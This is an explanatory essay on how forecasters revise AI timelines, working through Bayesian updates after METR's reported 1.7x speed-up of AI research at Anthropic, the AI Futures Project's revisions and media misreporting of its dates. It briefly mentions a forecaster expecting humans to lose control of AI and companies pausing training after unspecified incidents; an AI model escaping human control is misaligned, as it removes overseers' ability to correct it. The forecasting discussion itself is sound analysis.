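Unknown errors alone are a reason for a wider forecast, but not necessarily a later one. Suppose the model puts AC four years away. If progress is actually half as fast as the model assumes, AC is eight years away, and if it is twice as fast, AC is two years away. When both errors are equally likely, the mean moves later but the median stays the same. To move the median later, Lifland also has to believe that models leave out obstacles more often than sources of speed. That is plausible, since a model with a few equations leaves out many steps that could cause delays. But the record so far is mixed, because METR's assessment suggests that the new model erred in the opposite direction from the old one.

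Lifland's other correction is for training data. The model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. If useful data are harder to obtain, especially where developers cannot fully rely on AI-generated data, AC will take longer. Lifland guesses that accounting for this would delay AC a little. Unlike an allowance for unknown errors, this correction can be replaced by a measurement once someone finds out how much a lack of data is slowing developers.

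Halstead lists reasons to move the forecast in both directions. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a new research organisation, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks that software can check. He took this as a sign that human-level coding might be closer too. The forecasting model's investment data also dated from December, and he had since come to expect more spending. But progress could stall if AI becomes technically skilled much faster than it becomes trustworthy or good at judging what is true. He also expected any unknown problems to cause delays.

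On balance, Halstead decided that the model was too confident. It gave AC a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he cut to 60% and 80%. The second cut roughly doubles the chance that AC arrives after January 2035. If AC has not arrived by January 2030, the two cuts together also lower its chance of arriving in the next five years from about two in three to one in two.

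Halstead's cuts can be written as a mixture of two cases: either an unmodelled obstacle delays AC past 2035, or the model is right. The probability of the obstacle would have to be about 14% to lower a forecast from 70% to 60%, and about 11% to lower one from 90% to 80%. His adjustment therefore amounts to roughly a one-in-eight chance that the model is badly wrong about the coming decade. Stating it that way would help readers, because the chance of a serious obstacle is easier to argue about than a cut of ten percentage points.

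Forecasters who adjust several milestones also have to keep them consistent. A reader of the August post noticed that Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was December 2028, one month after his median for TED-AI, which should be the harder milestone. This can happen when a forecaster adjusts one date and leaves another as the model produced it. Halstead avoided the problem by adjusting the simulations. He gave more weight to those whose AC dates fitted his revised forecast, then limited the time from AC to TED-AI. He set the upper limit at two, five or ten years, or set no upper limit, with equal probability, to allow for AI that speeds up chip production. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, in case the model had left out steps that cannot be rushed.

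### How much weight other people's forecasts deserve

The AI Futures Project sees no consensus among experts, so it does not simply adopt their view. In December 2025, people at Anthropic and OpenAI named 2027 and 2028, forecasts on prediction platforms were for about 2030, and academics had given much later dates. An average of these dates would depend mainly on which groups the forecaster chose to include.

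Other people's opinions still influenced the parameters of the August forecast. Kokotajlo had partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on how fast uplift was growing, which made the date in his simple uplift forecast six months later. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on his blog thezvi, that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. If METR's figures are right, deferring to him moved Kokotajlo further from the truth, though one bad result does not make deference a mistake. Because Lifland's opinion already influences Kokotajlo's date, a reader who averages the two forecasters' published forecasts counts part of Lifland's opinion twice.

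Separate forecasts are more useful than a single agreed number, because they show how far apart the forecasters are and let readers give more weight to those they trust more. In August, Lifland gave AC a 50% chance of arriving by January 2030, Halstead gave it 60% and Kokotajlo slightly less than 90%. Weighting them equally gives about a two-in-three chance. In the comments, one reader asked why the forecasters had not persuaded each other, and doubted that their work could change anyone's mind while they still disagreed. Another replied that the disagreement was interesting in itself, given that they had similar information.

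Forecasts from outside the group deserve more weight when they add new evidence. Kwa's estimate that AI at least doubles researchers' output at Anthropic started from counts of merged code, so it is a useful check on uplift figures that came mostly from surveys. The forecasts that moved earlier in November 2026 added much less, because many of the forecasters were reacting to the same METR report and their revisions are not independent pieces of evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also notes that the most alarmed forecasters belong to a small circle (two of those it quotes, Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married to each other).

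They can still add something by how they interpret it. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi), Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while all the AI Futures forecasters consider it likely. He also thinks people should have revised their dates months before, when the companies were describing how fast they were moving. Company researchers see unreleased models and internal data that outsiders lack, but they also have commercial reasons to make progress sound fast. In the summer of 2026, outsiders had little way to tell which of the two explained the researchers' early dates.

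## Revising the forecast after a surprising result

In August 2026, the AI Futures forecasters thought it very unlikely that AI would be speeding up overall AI progress by 1.7x in November. When METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that it was, they had to decide how much one surprising measurement should change a forecast based on years of evidence. A forecaster can calculate this with Bayes' rule if they can estimate how likely the measurement was under each hypothesis.

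### Two worlds and one measurement

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a fast world, in which AI already speeds up AI research a great deal, and 90% to a slow world, in which it doesn't. An evaluator then reports that progress at a leading company has nearly doubled. The forecaster thinks such a report had a 60% chance of appearing in the fast world and a 5% chance in the slow one. The new probability of the fast world is:

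(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 57%

The report was 12 times as likely in the fast world (60% / 5%). Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio moves them from 1:9 to 12:9.

The measurement might be less reliable than this. The evaluator's index may favour the tasks on which the company's models have improved most, or the company may have progressed unusually slowly in the earlier period. If such flaws have about a one-in-five chance of producing a false doubling, the chance of seeing this report in the slow world rises from 5% to roughly 25%. The likelihood ratio then falls to 2.4, and the updated probability of the fast world falls to 21%. The same reported doubling makes the fast world more likely than not only if the forecaster trusts the measurement enough.

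The starting probability matters just as much:

| Probability of the fast world before the report | After a reliable report | After an unreliable report |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 57% | 21% |
| 30% | 84% | 51% |

Suppose that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has an 80% chance of arriving before 2028 in the fast world and a 10% chance in the slow one. The forecaster who initially gave the fast world a 10% probability therefore started with a 17% chance of SAR before 2028. The reliable report raises that chance to 50%, which moves the median to the end of 2027. The unreliable report raises it only to 25%, so the median stays among the slow world's later dates.

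### Greenblatt's revision towards later dates

The same rule applies when an expected event fails to happen. At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year. Developers had only begun to scale up reinforcement learning, and larger training runs might finally work well. A few weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5, his median prediction for its 50% time horizon was 2 hours 45 minutes, and he said more than six hours would suggest unusually fast progress. METR estimated it at 2 hours 17 minutes.

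In August 2025 Greenblatt moved his forecast for the full automation of AI research and development:

| Full automation | Start of 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| Between then and the start of 2033 | 25% | 30% |
| Later or never | 50% | 55% |

The forecaster's probability of automation by 2029 fell by ten percentage points, and his probability for each of the two later periods rose by five. His odds of automation by 2029 fell from 1:3 to about 1:6, so he treated the year's events as roughly half as likely if automation was coming by 2029 as if it was not. His probability of automation by 2033 hardly changed, because most of the ways to reach it by then did not require a jump in 2025.

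He explained the new numbers starting with time horizons, which he expected to double every 170 days. At that rate, AI would reach 80% success on one-month tasks in about four years. Reaching that mark by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. He guessed that fully automating research engineering would take about two more years after the one-month mark, and that automating the rest of AI research would take another three months to a year and a half. Together, these estimates put full automation between the end of 2031 and early 2033, in line with the 45% chance he gave it by the start of 2033.

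A reader of the post asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one model. OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. If so, a modest GPT-5 was fairly likely even with fast progress, and it should have changed his forecast less. But Greenblatt had other evidence, since no other developer had produced a jump by August either.

The year's results also gave some forecasters a reason to move earlier. Progress had been at or a little above the long-term trend, which counted against a sudden jump but also against the idea that AI had nearly stopped improving after GPT-4. An invented example shows how two people can respond to this in opposite ways:

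| World | Chance of steady progress in 2025 | Chance of automation by 2029 | Optimist's starting weight | Sceptic's starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 20% | 70% | 40% | 5% |
| Steady progress | 70% | 15% | 50% | 35% |
| Stall | 20% | 1% | 10% | 60% |

After a year of steady progress, the optimist's probability of automation by 2029 falls from 36% to 24%, while the sceptic's rises from 9% to 12%. Their forecasts move in opposite directions, even though they agree on what the evidence means, because the optimist has mostly ruled out a jump in progress and the sceptic has mostly ruled out a stall.

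Greenblatt later revised his forecast in the other direction. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he concluded that AI was further along than he had thought, was already more useful at a given level of capability, and would therefore progress faster in 2026. He attributed his earlier view to underestimating time horizons on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. He had expected them to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long, possibly more than 100.

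### The revision of 10 November 2026

The AI Futures Project published its revision five days after METR's report. Lifland and colleagues say they wrote it quickly because of the urgency and may have made some modelling errors, but they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Even in Kokotajlo's August model, a speed-up of 1.7x by November had less than a 4% chance.

They calculate that such a speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario's multiplier is higher, at 1.9x by the end of 2026, but it covers software research alone. For overall progress to speed up by 1.7x, software has to improve 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast as before.

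To see what the result implied for later dates, Lifland and colleagues kept the AI Futures Model as it was and filtered its simulations:

1. Draw a value for every uncertain parameter, such as how quickly AI's research taste improves.
2. Run the model with those values and record how much AI speeds up progress at each date.
3. Discard the runs that do not match METR's result for November 2026.
4. Read the arrival dates of SAR from the runs that remain.

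Keeping only the simulations that match the observation applies Bayes' rule to thousands of hypotheses, one for each simulation. The filter treats the observation as certain in the matching runs and impossible in the rest. Less than 4% of the runs in Kokotajlo's version reach 1.7x, so filtering a set of 10,000 would leave fewer than 400.

In the remaining runs, the median date for SAR is February 2027, only three months after the observation. The model produces a large speed-up only if AI is already good at research, so the filter keeps the runs with very capable AI. In the median remaining run, AI has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. It still has to reach the level of the best researchers, but it is already improving quickly and speeding up its own development.

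Adding a second observation, that AI was already speeding up progress by 1.2x in May, makes the date later, even though it means AI was helping earlier. With the November value fixed, a higher value in May means slower growth in between. Most runs that passed the November filter had grown faster than is consistent with the May figure. If the extra progress from AI rises from 0.2 to 0.7 of the old rate in six months, it doubles every 3.3 months, and AI would triple the pace of progress five months after November. If it starts from 0.1, it doubles every 2.1 months, and AI would triple the pace just over three months after November.

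### Simpler extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues also used several methods that need fewer assumptions:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point adds to the speed-up of software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the levels of automation that Anthropic reports | Late 2027 |
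| Tom Davidson's simple model of a feedback loop in software | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend self-reported speed-ups of research labour exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The two dates for research taste differ in whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. This method assumes that progress continues at its recent speed without accelerating further, so the date is early only because that speed is well above the historical one.

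The ECI method gives December 2027 if Anthropic's staff reported their speed-ups accurately, and July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier and the whole speed-up came since then. As with the May observation, less help in the past implies steeper growth and an earlier date. The forecast therefore varies by five months depending on how useful AI was in late 2025, which is uncertain.

Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes that AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software, without more chips, and it provides no date for forecasters who doubt that assumption.

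Forecasts for the automation levels depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads" rose from about 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line through these two points reaches 95% around the end of 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same points, which climbs fastest in the middle, reaches 95% in March 2027. Even 95% would not amount to a SAR, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

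The methods agree to within about a year, but most of them use data from Anthropic, and the first is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. The methods based on automation levels and self-reported speed-ups do not need METR's 1.7x, and they give late 2027 and mid-2028. A forecaster who rejected METR's estimate but trusted Anthropic's own figures would therefore still get a date well before Lifland's earlier median of about 2030. Someone who trusted neither would have little reason to change their forecast.

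After considering all of this, each of the group's forecasters expected SAR to arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Individual forecasters also gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) chances ranging from 35% to 65% of arriving before 2028. METR's report was the largest single influence on the forecasts. They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially, although the same post urges companies and governments to do so.

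### What filtering is worth when the model failed

The filter assumes that the model is right and that the world happens to follow one of its rarer paths. An observation to which the model gave less than 4% is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose a forecaster had 80% confidence in the model, which gave the observation a 4% chance, and 20% in the possibility of some serious error, in which case the observation had a 20% chance. Then:

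(0.80 × 0.04) / (0.80 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.20) ≈ 44%

Confidence in the model falls from 80% to 44%. The February 2027 median should then get less than half the weight, and the rest should go to forecasts that don't depend on the model.

How to revise those forecasts depends on what went wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered changing the model's parameter values and its structure, but they describe this analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidate explanations is that coding by AI close to an Automated Coder speeds up research more than the model assumes. If so, Anthropic could have reached 1.7x with AI whose research taste was still well below that of a median researcher. SAR would then be further away than the filtered runs imply, because AI would still have to acquire most of the judgement it needs.

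Other errors would make the date earlier. For instance, if good ideas are running out more slowly than the model assumes, AI's help produces more progress both now and later. So the surprise shows that the old forecast was wrong about the present, but not whether the filtered forecast's date is too early or too late.

One way to test the surviving runs is to check what else they predict. In the typical surviving run, AI has the taste of a median researcher by September 2026, and the evidence for that is mixed. Claude Opus 5 matched experts on P-Zero Research's checkable tasks, but models did badly when METR asked them to design evaluations. If AI's taste is lower than in these runs, they match the 1.7x for the wrong reason. The May observation was another such check, and it already showed that the typical surviving run had grown too fast.

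Filtering on 1.7x also ignores how uncertain that number is. METR's range for the overall acceleration starts at 1.3x, and low accelerations were much more common in the August simulations. A better filter would keep every run and weight it by how well it fits the measurement. With made-up numbers for everything except the 4%:

| Speed-up from AI | Share of simulations before | Chance of a result like METR's | Share afterwards |
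|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.2x | 80% | 10% | 48% |
| About 1.45x | 16% | 40% | 38% |
| 1.7x or more | 4% | 60% | 14% |

The measurement fits the last row best, but most of the probability stays in the first two rows because the forecaster put so much there to begin with. The share of the fastest runs still more than triples. A forecaster who immediately adopts the filtered date of February 2027 is in effect treating METR's central estimate as exact.

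The filtered model is still useful despite these problems. It shows what the group's assumptions imply once AI is already helping this much, and unlike the straight-line methods, it can follow AI's effect on its own development past SAR. But its median is a poor choice for the headline date, and the simpler extrapolations deserve more weight for SAR. They support a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for a forecaster who accepts Anthropic's data.

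### From SAR to TED-AI

Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, then became less comfortable with them over the following weeks. One of his objections applies even if the findings are correct. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, which is evidence about when AI can take over that research, but not evidence that AI researchers will then quickly produce AI that outperforms experts in every other field.

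The chance of TED-AI before 2028 is the chance of SAR by then multiplied by the chance that TED-AI follows in the time left. A forecaster who gives SAR 70% and TED-AI 50% must therefore think TED-AI has about a 71% chance of following SAR in time. Suppose another forecaster puts that chance at 20%. If both raise their chance of SAR from 20% to 70% after reading METR's report, the first forecaster's chance of TED-AI rises from 14% to 50%, and the second's from 4% to 14%.

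As Tadepalli notes, people who expect advanced AI to take a long time usually dispute this second step. They think progress towards TED-AI will depend on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. He finds it plausible that tasks with no clear right answer will hold AI back, but says he has not thought about it enough to take a side.

Mowshowitz gives the standard reply on thezvi that a company with a SAR can use it to build better AI, so TED-AI soon follows. Superhuman researchers might, for example, find ways for AI to learn a profession from far fewer examples. That would remove part of the obstacle, but some data would still take time to collect because someone has to wait for patients to recover or for a factory to run. Nobody has yet tested whether a SAR could do what the reply claims, either. Tadepalli's objection therefore justifies a smaller revision for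 TED-AI than for SAR.

### A revision that was overdue

Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 a little below 50%. He writes on thezvi that, without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He thinks anyone who gives superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance is clearly mistaken, but he worries that some people now treat it as the expected outcome.

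His main complaint, on thezvi, is about timing. He points out that Anthropic's system cards had already reported much of the acceleration, the first about six weeks before METR's report. He had already revised his views substantially and made only minor changes in November. He says a major revision after the report was probably wise, but it showed that the forecaster had already been mistaken before it came out.

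This does not follow for everyone. In the two-world example, Anthropic's own claim might have had a likelihood ratio of only 2.4, because a company preparing to sell shares has reasons to make its progress look fast. That would have moved a cautious forecaster from 10% to 21%. METR's staff then saw the internal evidence and reached a similar figure, and if this brought the combined ratio to 12, the forecaster was right to move to 57%. Someone who had fully trusted Anthropic in September would already have been near 57% and had little reason to update further. Both forecasters end up near 57%, and which of them was right in September depends on how trustworthy Anthropic's claims were.

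The complaint is more justified against people who had ignored the company's claims altogether. It also applies to forecasters who revise only every few months. The AI Futures Project had last published in August, so its November revision included whatever it had learned since then from the system cards and other news. This makes METR's report look more decisive than it was.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

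Some sceptics revised their forecasts little or not at all, because Anthropic had removed so much of METR's evidence. One wrote that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones. Cotra, who accepts METR's conclusions, agreed that the debate most urgently needs far more concrete evidence. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* adds that METR relied on Anthropic's internal index instead of the better-known public one, so readers have to guess a lot when deciding how much to believe.

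Critics also doubt METR's independence, because it needs Anthropic's cooperation to get access. According to Mother Jones, METR disclosed that one co-author was offered a job at Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR now requires recusal in such cases. It takes no money from AI companies, and none of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time.

These are all reasons to lower the likelihood ratio. But a forecaster should leave the forecast unchanged only if the ratio is exactly 1, meaning that METR would have been just as likely to publish this result if AI were hardly speeding up Anthropic at all. That is hard to believe, because METR's staff had expected much less acceleration and the internal evidence changed most of their minds. Even the ratio of 2.4 from the unreliable case raises the probability of the fast world from 10% to 21%.

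Some sceptics may still think the fast world is unlikely after the result because they started with a low probability. Noahpinion describes an analysis in which Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Someone who infers from this that the fast world is only 2% likely will move to 5% after an unreliable report. Noahpinion also describes the opposite view, held by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from useless to superb within a few years. Someone he convinces might start at 30% and move to 51% after the same report.

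Naam's choice to use figures from OpenAI and Google instead of Anthropic's is reasonable for estimating the length of tasks agents can complete at work, but outsiders can't audit OpenAI's figures either. Publishing more detail makes mistakes easier to spot, but it doesn't show whether the company published its data selectively. Google and OpenAI may also be getting less help from AI than Anthropic is. The date of the first SAR depends on whichever company gets there first, so slow progress at two companies only partly offsets fast progress at a third.

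OpenAI's result should partly offset METR's. On a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress, and Mother Jones considers OpenAI's data richer. If that result was half as likely in the fast world as in the slow one, a forecaster who put the fast world at 57% after METR's report should lower that to 40%. Tadepalli calls people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric" and describes people who posted that METR's findings made them feel physically ill. A forecaster who responds that strongly to signs of acceleration should also respond when a company like OpenAI finds little of it.

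### Why the next revision should be hard to predict

Asymmetric revisions are a problem because they make a forecast drift in a direction the forecaster could have foreseen. Suppose someone is waiting for a report and thinks there is an 80% chance it will raise their probability of SAR before 2028 to 50%, and a 20% chance it will lower it to 10%. Their probability should already be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If it is only 20%, they have not accounted for what they already expect the report to show.

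In general, the average of the possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, has to equal the present probability. The two-world example obeys this rule. The forecaster began at 10% and had a 10.5% chance of seeing the report, which would raise the probability of the fast world to 57%. Without the report, the probability would fall to about 4.5%:

0.105 × 57% + 0.895 × 4.5% ≈ 10%

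Before the report, the forecaster could say that a small move down was much more likely than a move up. But the expected change was zero, because the move up would have been large enough to offset its lower probability.

Forecast dates behave in the same way. In the seven-year example at the start of this subject, with a 25% chance of arrival in 2028 and a long tail after it, the mean date is mid-2038. There is a 75% chance that 2028 passes without the milestone, which would move the mean to 2042, and a 25% chance that the milestone arrives that year, ten years before the mean. A forecaster can therefore expect to announce a delay in 2029 without being inconsistent. The possible changes in a median don't have to balance in this way, so the rule is best applied to the probability of a fixed event, such as SAR before 2028.

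The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its forecasts in both directions. In December 2025, by its own account, its new model moved the forecast for full coding automation three to five years later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". In April, August and November 2026, the group moved its dates earlier. Three revisions in the same direction could mean that it was reacting too slowly each time, but if each direction were equally likely, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time.

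Lifland's longer record is more suggestive. His median for AGI moved in steps from about 2060 in 2021 to about 2035 by early 2026, and an observer could reasonably have predicted that he would keep moving it earlier. Still, if AGI does arrive soon, even a forecaster who made every revision correctly would show a similar run of earlier dates, because the probability of an early arrival has to rise to 100%.

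Forecasters can predict how their uncertainty will change a little better than how their dates will change. One of the model's developers wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that another year of data should on average make the forecast more precise, or "we're messing something up", but that the uncertainty could easily grow. The range will probably narrow if the milestone starts to look closer, but if it starts to look further away, the probability spreads over many more years, when compute and research staff also grow more slowly.

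The August update seemed to fit the first case. The dates had moved slightly earlier, and the AI Futures Project wrote that better modelling and evidence made it feel "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR's result surprised the group. A good forecaster can be surprised once, particularly when tracking dozens of quantities. But the speed-up from AI is central to the model, so the group had good reason to widen its range in November as well as move it.

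## Reporting a revised forecast

Other people can use a revised forecast only if they can tell what the forecaster changed and why. They need six things:

- the milestone and its definition
- the old and new distributions for that milestone, or at least the 10%, 50% and 90% dates
- the model's output, separate from the forecaster's final view
- each cause of the change, with its share of the shift
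- the conditions that the forecast assumes
- a dated record that readers can check later

The AI Futures Project's revision of December 2025 supplies most of these. In this form, Lifland's part of it looks like this:

| Part of the report | Lifland's revision |
|---|---|
| Milestone | Automated Coder (AC), which could replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Old forecast (April 2025) | Median of 2030, for a superhuman coder |
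| New forecast | 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032, 90% by 2085 |
| Model's output | 50% by late 2030, 90% by 2062 |
| Reasons for departing from the model | Unknown errors in the model, possible shortage of data |
| Causes of the five-year shift in the model's date for a superhuman coder | Less help from AI before full automation of coding (2 years), new parameter estimates (1), slower growth in compute and staff (1), experimental compute (1) |
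| Conditions | Unclear whether the forecast allows for deliberate slowdowns |
| Record | Post of 31 December 2025, with a marked correction of 8 January 2026 |

The rows are not fully comparable. The old forecast is for a harder milestone than the new one, so the two-year gap between the medians understates how far Lifland's view moved. The listed causes explain the shift in the model's date, but nobody has broken down the shift in his final view by cause. His own date moved less than the model's, partly because he had already set it later than the old model's output. If slower growth in time horizons caused the same share of the shift in his final view as in the model's (0.6 years out of five), measurements account for only about three months of it.

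Lifland's dates for TED-AI are easier to compare because he forecast the same milestone throughout. The AI Futures Project lists his medians as 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July, 2035 in November and January 2035 in January 2026. He attributes the July shift of about two years to corrections to the old model and to evidence that AI tools had slowed developers down, and the similar shift in November to early results from the new model.

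A report should also compare the model's forecast with the forecaster's final view separately for each milestone. In January 2026, Lifland's forecast for AC was about a year and a half later than his model's, but his forecast for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing chips and its effect on the wider economy. A reader who assumed that the AC gap also applied to TED-AI would misjudge the model's TED-AI date by about three years.

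### What readers lose when a part is missing

Reporting only the median can hide a change completely. In December 2025 Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution in both directions. He gave AGI about a 9% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of still not having arrived in 2050. The median shows neither probability, though the first would matter to someone planning for an emergency in 2026.

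Forecasters can forget why they revised a forecast if they do not write down their reasons. Lifland's largest recorded revision moved his AGI median from 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024. He no longer remembers exactly why, though he suspects that GPT-4 and Cotra's revision contributed. He thinks his next move, to 2035, came partly from spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Readers would probably give that reason less weight than a benchmark result, but only if they knew about it. A commenter on a forum copy of the January post wanted the group to explain which facts or ideas it had changed its mind about, which the commenter considered more interesting than the change in dates.

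Kokotajlo disclosed an unusual gap in his December forecast. It left out private information that he expected to move him towards earlier dates, and that he planned to return to within about three months. He could have moved his median straight away, but the disclosure at least let readers know that they might want to treat the published median as slightly too late.

He also listed in advance what would change his mind. For example, he would take fourfold growth in AI revenue during 2026 as evidence for earlier dates, and growth of twofold or less as evidence for later ones. Such a list makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

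Old records are also less exact than they look on a chart. When plotting its forecasters' histories, the group treated a bare year such as "2030" as the middle of that year. The 2070 median plotted for Kokotajlo in 2018 is a guess based on a single forecast, a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. His November 2020 figure is for a "point of no return", while his November 2023 figure is for the automation of almost all remote jobs. A reader can trust the general direction of such a chart, but a move of a year or two may reflect only how the group filled in missing information.

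A good record keeps old numbers visible when new ones replace them. When more data came in after Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, they added a dated note saying that the pace was closer to 75% and left the original 65% in place above it.

### How 2034 became Kokotajlo's date for AGI

When the AI Futures Project released its new model, the model's website opened with Lifland's median settings. The 2034 date in the news coverage apparently came from that page. The date was for superintelligence, which the group defines as AI much better than the best humans at nearly every kind of mental work.

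The first articles mostly reported the right milestone. The Independent gave 2034 as the model's prediction for superintelligence and quoted Kokotajlo's own forecast of "around 2030" in the same story. *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's retelling of the Guardian's story, also tied the date to superintelligence. It explained that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that other team members expected later dates. The Irish technology site TechCentral.ie repeated the superintelligence date on 7 January.

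As the story spread, the milestone forecast for 2034 changed from superintelligence to AGI. Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline*, which cites "multiple outlets", mentions AGI in its headline but gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence in its text. By 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) was reporting that in January Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for AGI from 2027 to 2034.

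Almost every part of that sentence is wrong. The 2034 date was for superintelligence and came from Lifland's settings, and 2027 was the scenario's most likely year. Kokotajlo's own AGI median had moved by less than three years, not seven.

The group had published its clarification on 27 January. The group objected to articles that confused the mode with the median, implied it had been confident about 2027, or presented the website's default date as Kokotajlo's view. It accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. It changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*. It also wrote to the contact address of each publication. The group told a commenter on the forum copy that it had heard back from only one publication, which denied any mistake in its article. The commenter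 advised the group to write directly to the journalists and their editors.

By October the claim was also out of date. In April and again in August, Kokotajlo had moved his forecasts to earlier dates, and his August median for TED-AI was November 2028. Voss cites a benchmark score from September 2026 but uses a forecast that was nine months old. The error also affects the article's argument, which presents Kokotajlo as one of several experts who have become more doubtful about AGI, although he had spent most of the year shortening his timelines.

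Summaries can exaggerate in the opposite direction too. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduces a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, by writing that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year". At the start of the conversation, Kokotajlo says it is slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, but that it could be 2028 or 2029. He expects humans to lose control of AI in the following years unless someone slows the companies down substantially. The introduction omits both the uncertainty and the condition.

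### "As fast as is technically feasible"

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made its forecasts conditional on there being no non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, because its members had been forecasting different things. Notes published with the model implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about the question, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. The group corrected the notes. It considers a forecast that assumes no slowdowns more informative than an attempt to guess how likely each degree of slowdown is.

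There is a good case for a forecast that assumes the government won't slow AI down, because a government deciding whether to do so needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. If the forecast assumed that the government would act, the government might see the later dates and conclude that it didn't need to.

But a forecast with this condition is not a forecast of what will happen. To get one, a reader also has to estimate the chance of a slowdown and its effect. Suppose that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down and a 15% chance if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is:

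0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15% = 46.5%

SAR is more likely than not to arrive by then with the condition, but more likely to arrive later without it, even though the reader agrees with the forecaster about the technology.

The condition that the leading companies go as fast as is technically feasible almost immediately proved false. The AI Futures Project published its update on 16 August. Two days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. By the end of the month, Anthropic had reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, and in September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after another incident.

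A two-week pause has little direct effect on a date more than a year away. It matters more as evidence that companies will stop some of their work when something goes wrong, which makes longer pauses more plausible. Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that milestones will arrive later if AI companies or governments act together to limit progress.

By November, Lifland and colleagues were instead assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown", a looser condition that a two-week pause probably would not break. They did not say how long a pause must be to count as substantial. If SAR arrives in early 2028 after three months of pauses, critics could call the forecast wrong and the forecasters could reply that its condition had not been met. A stated limit, such as three months in total without frontier training at the leading company, would settle this in advance.

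Slowdowns are also more likely when AI is improving fast, because fast progress tends to produce more frightening incidents. Suppose that SAR is technically possible by the end of 2027 in 60% of cases. Somebody slows AI down in half of those cases, but in only a tenth of the others. Among the cases with no slowdown, SAR arrives on time in just 45%:

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 45%

The forecaster's 60% describes what would happen if nobody ever chose to slow down. Someone who checked it only against cases without a slowdown would wrongly conclude that the forecaster was overconfident.

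### Ranges, panels and interactive models

Most people hear about timelines from interviews, where forecasters tend to give a range of years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) collects recent statements by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, or between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. In May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or possibly sooner, and he has since moved to 2028 or 2029.

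The near end of his range moved two to three years earlier, and the far end moved six to seven. The range shrank from five years to two, so he has become much more certain if both ranges represent the same degree of confidence. But he gave no probability for either range, so the newer one may cover only the years he considers most likely. In August, by comparison, Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates for AC were 39 months apart, and he was the most confident of his group's three forecasters.

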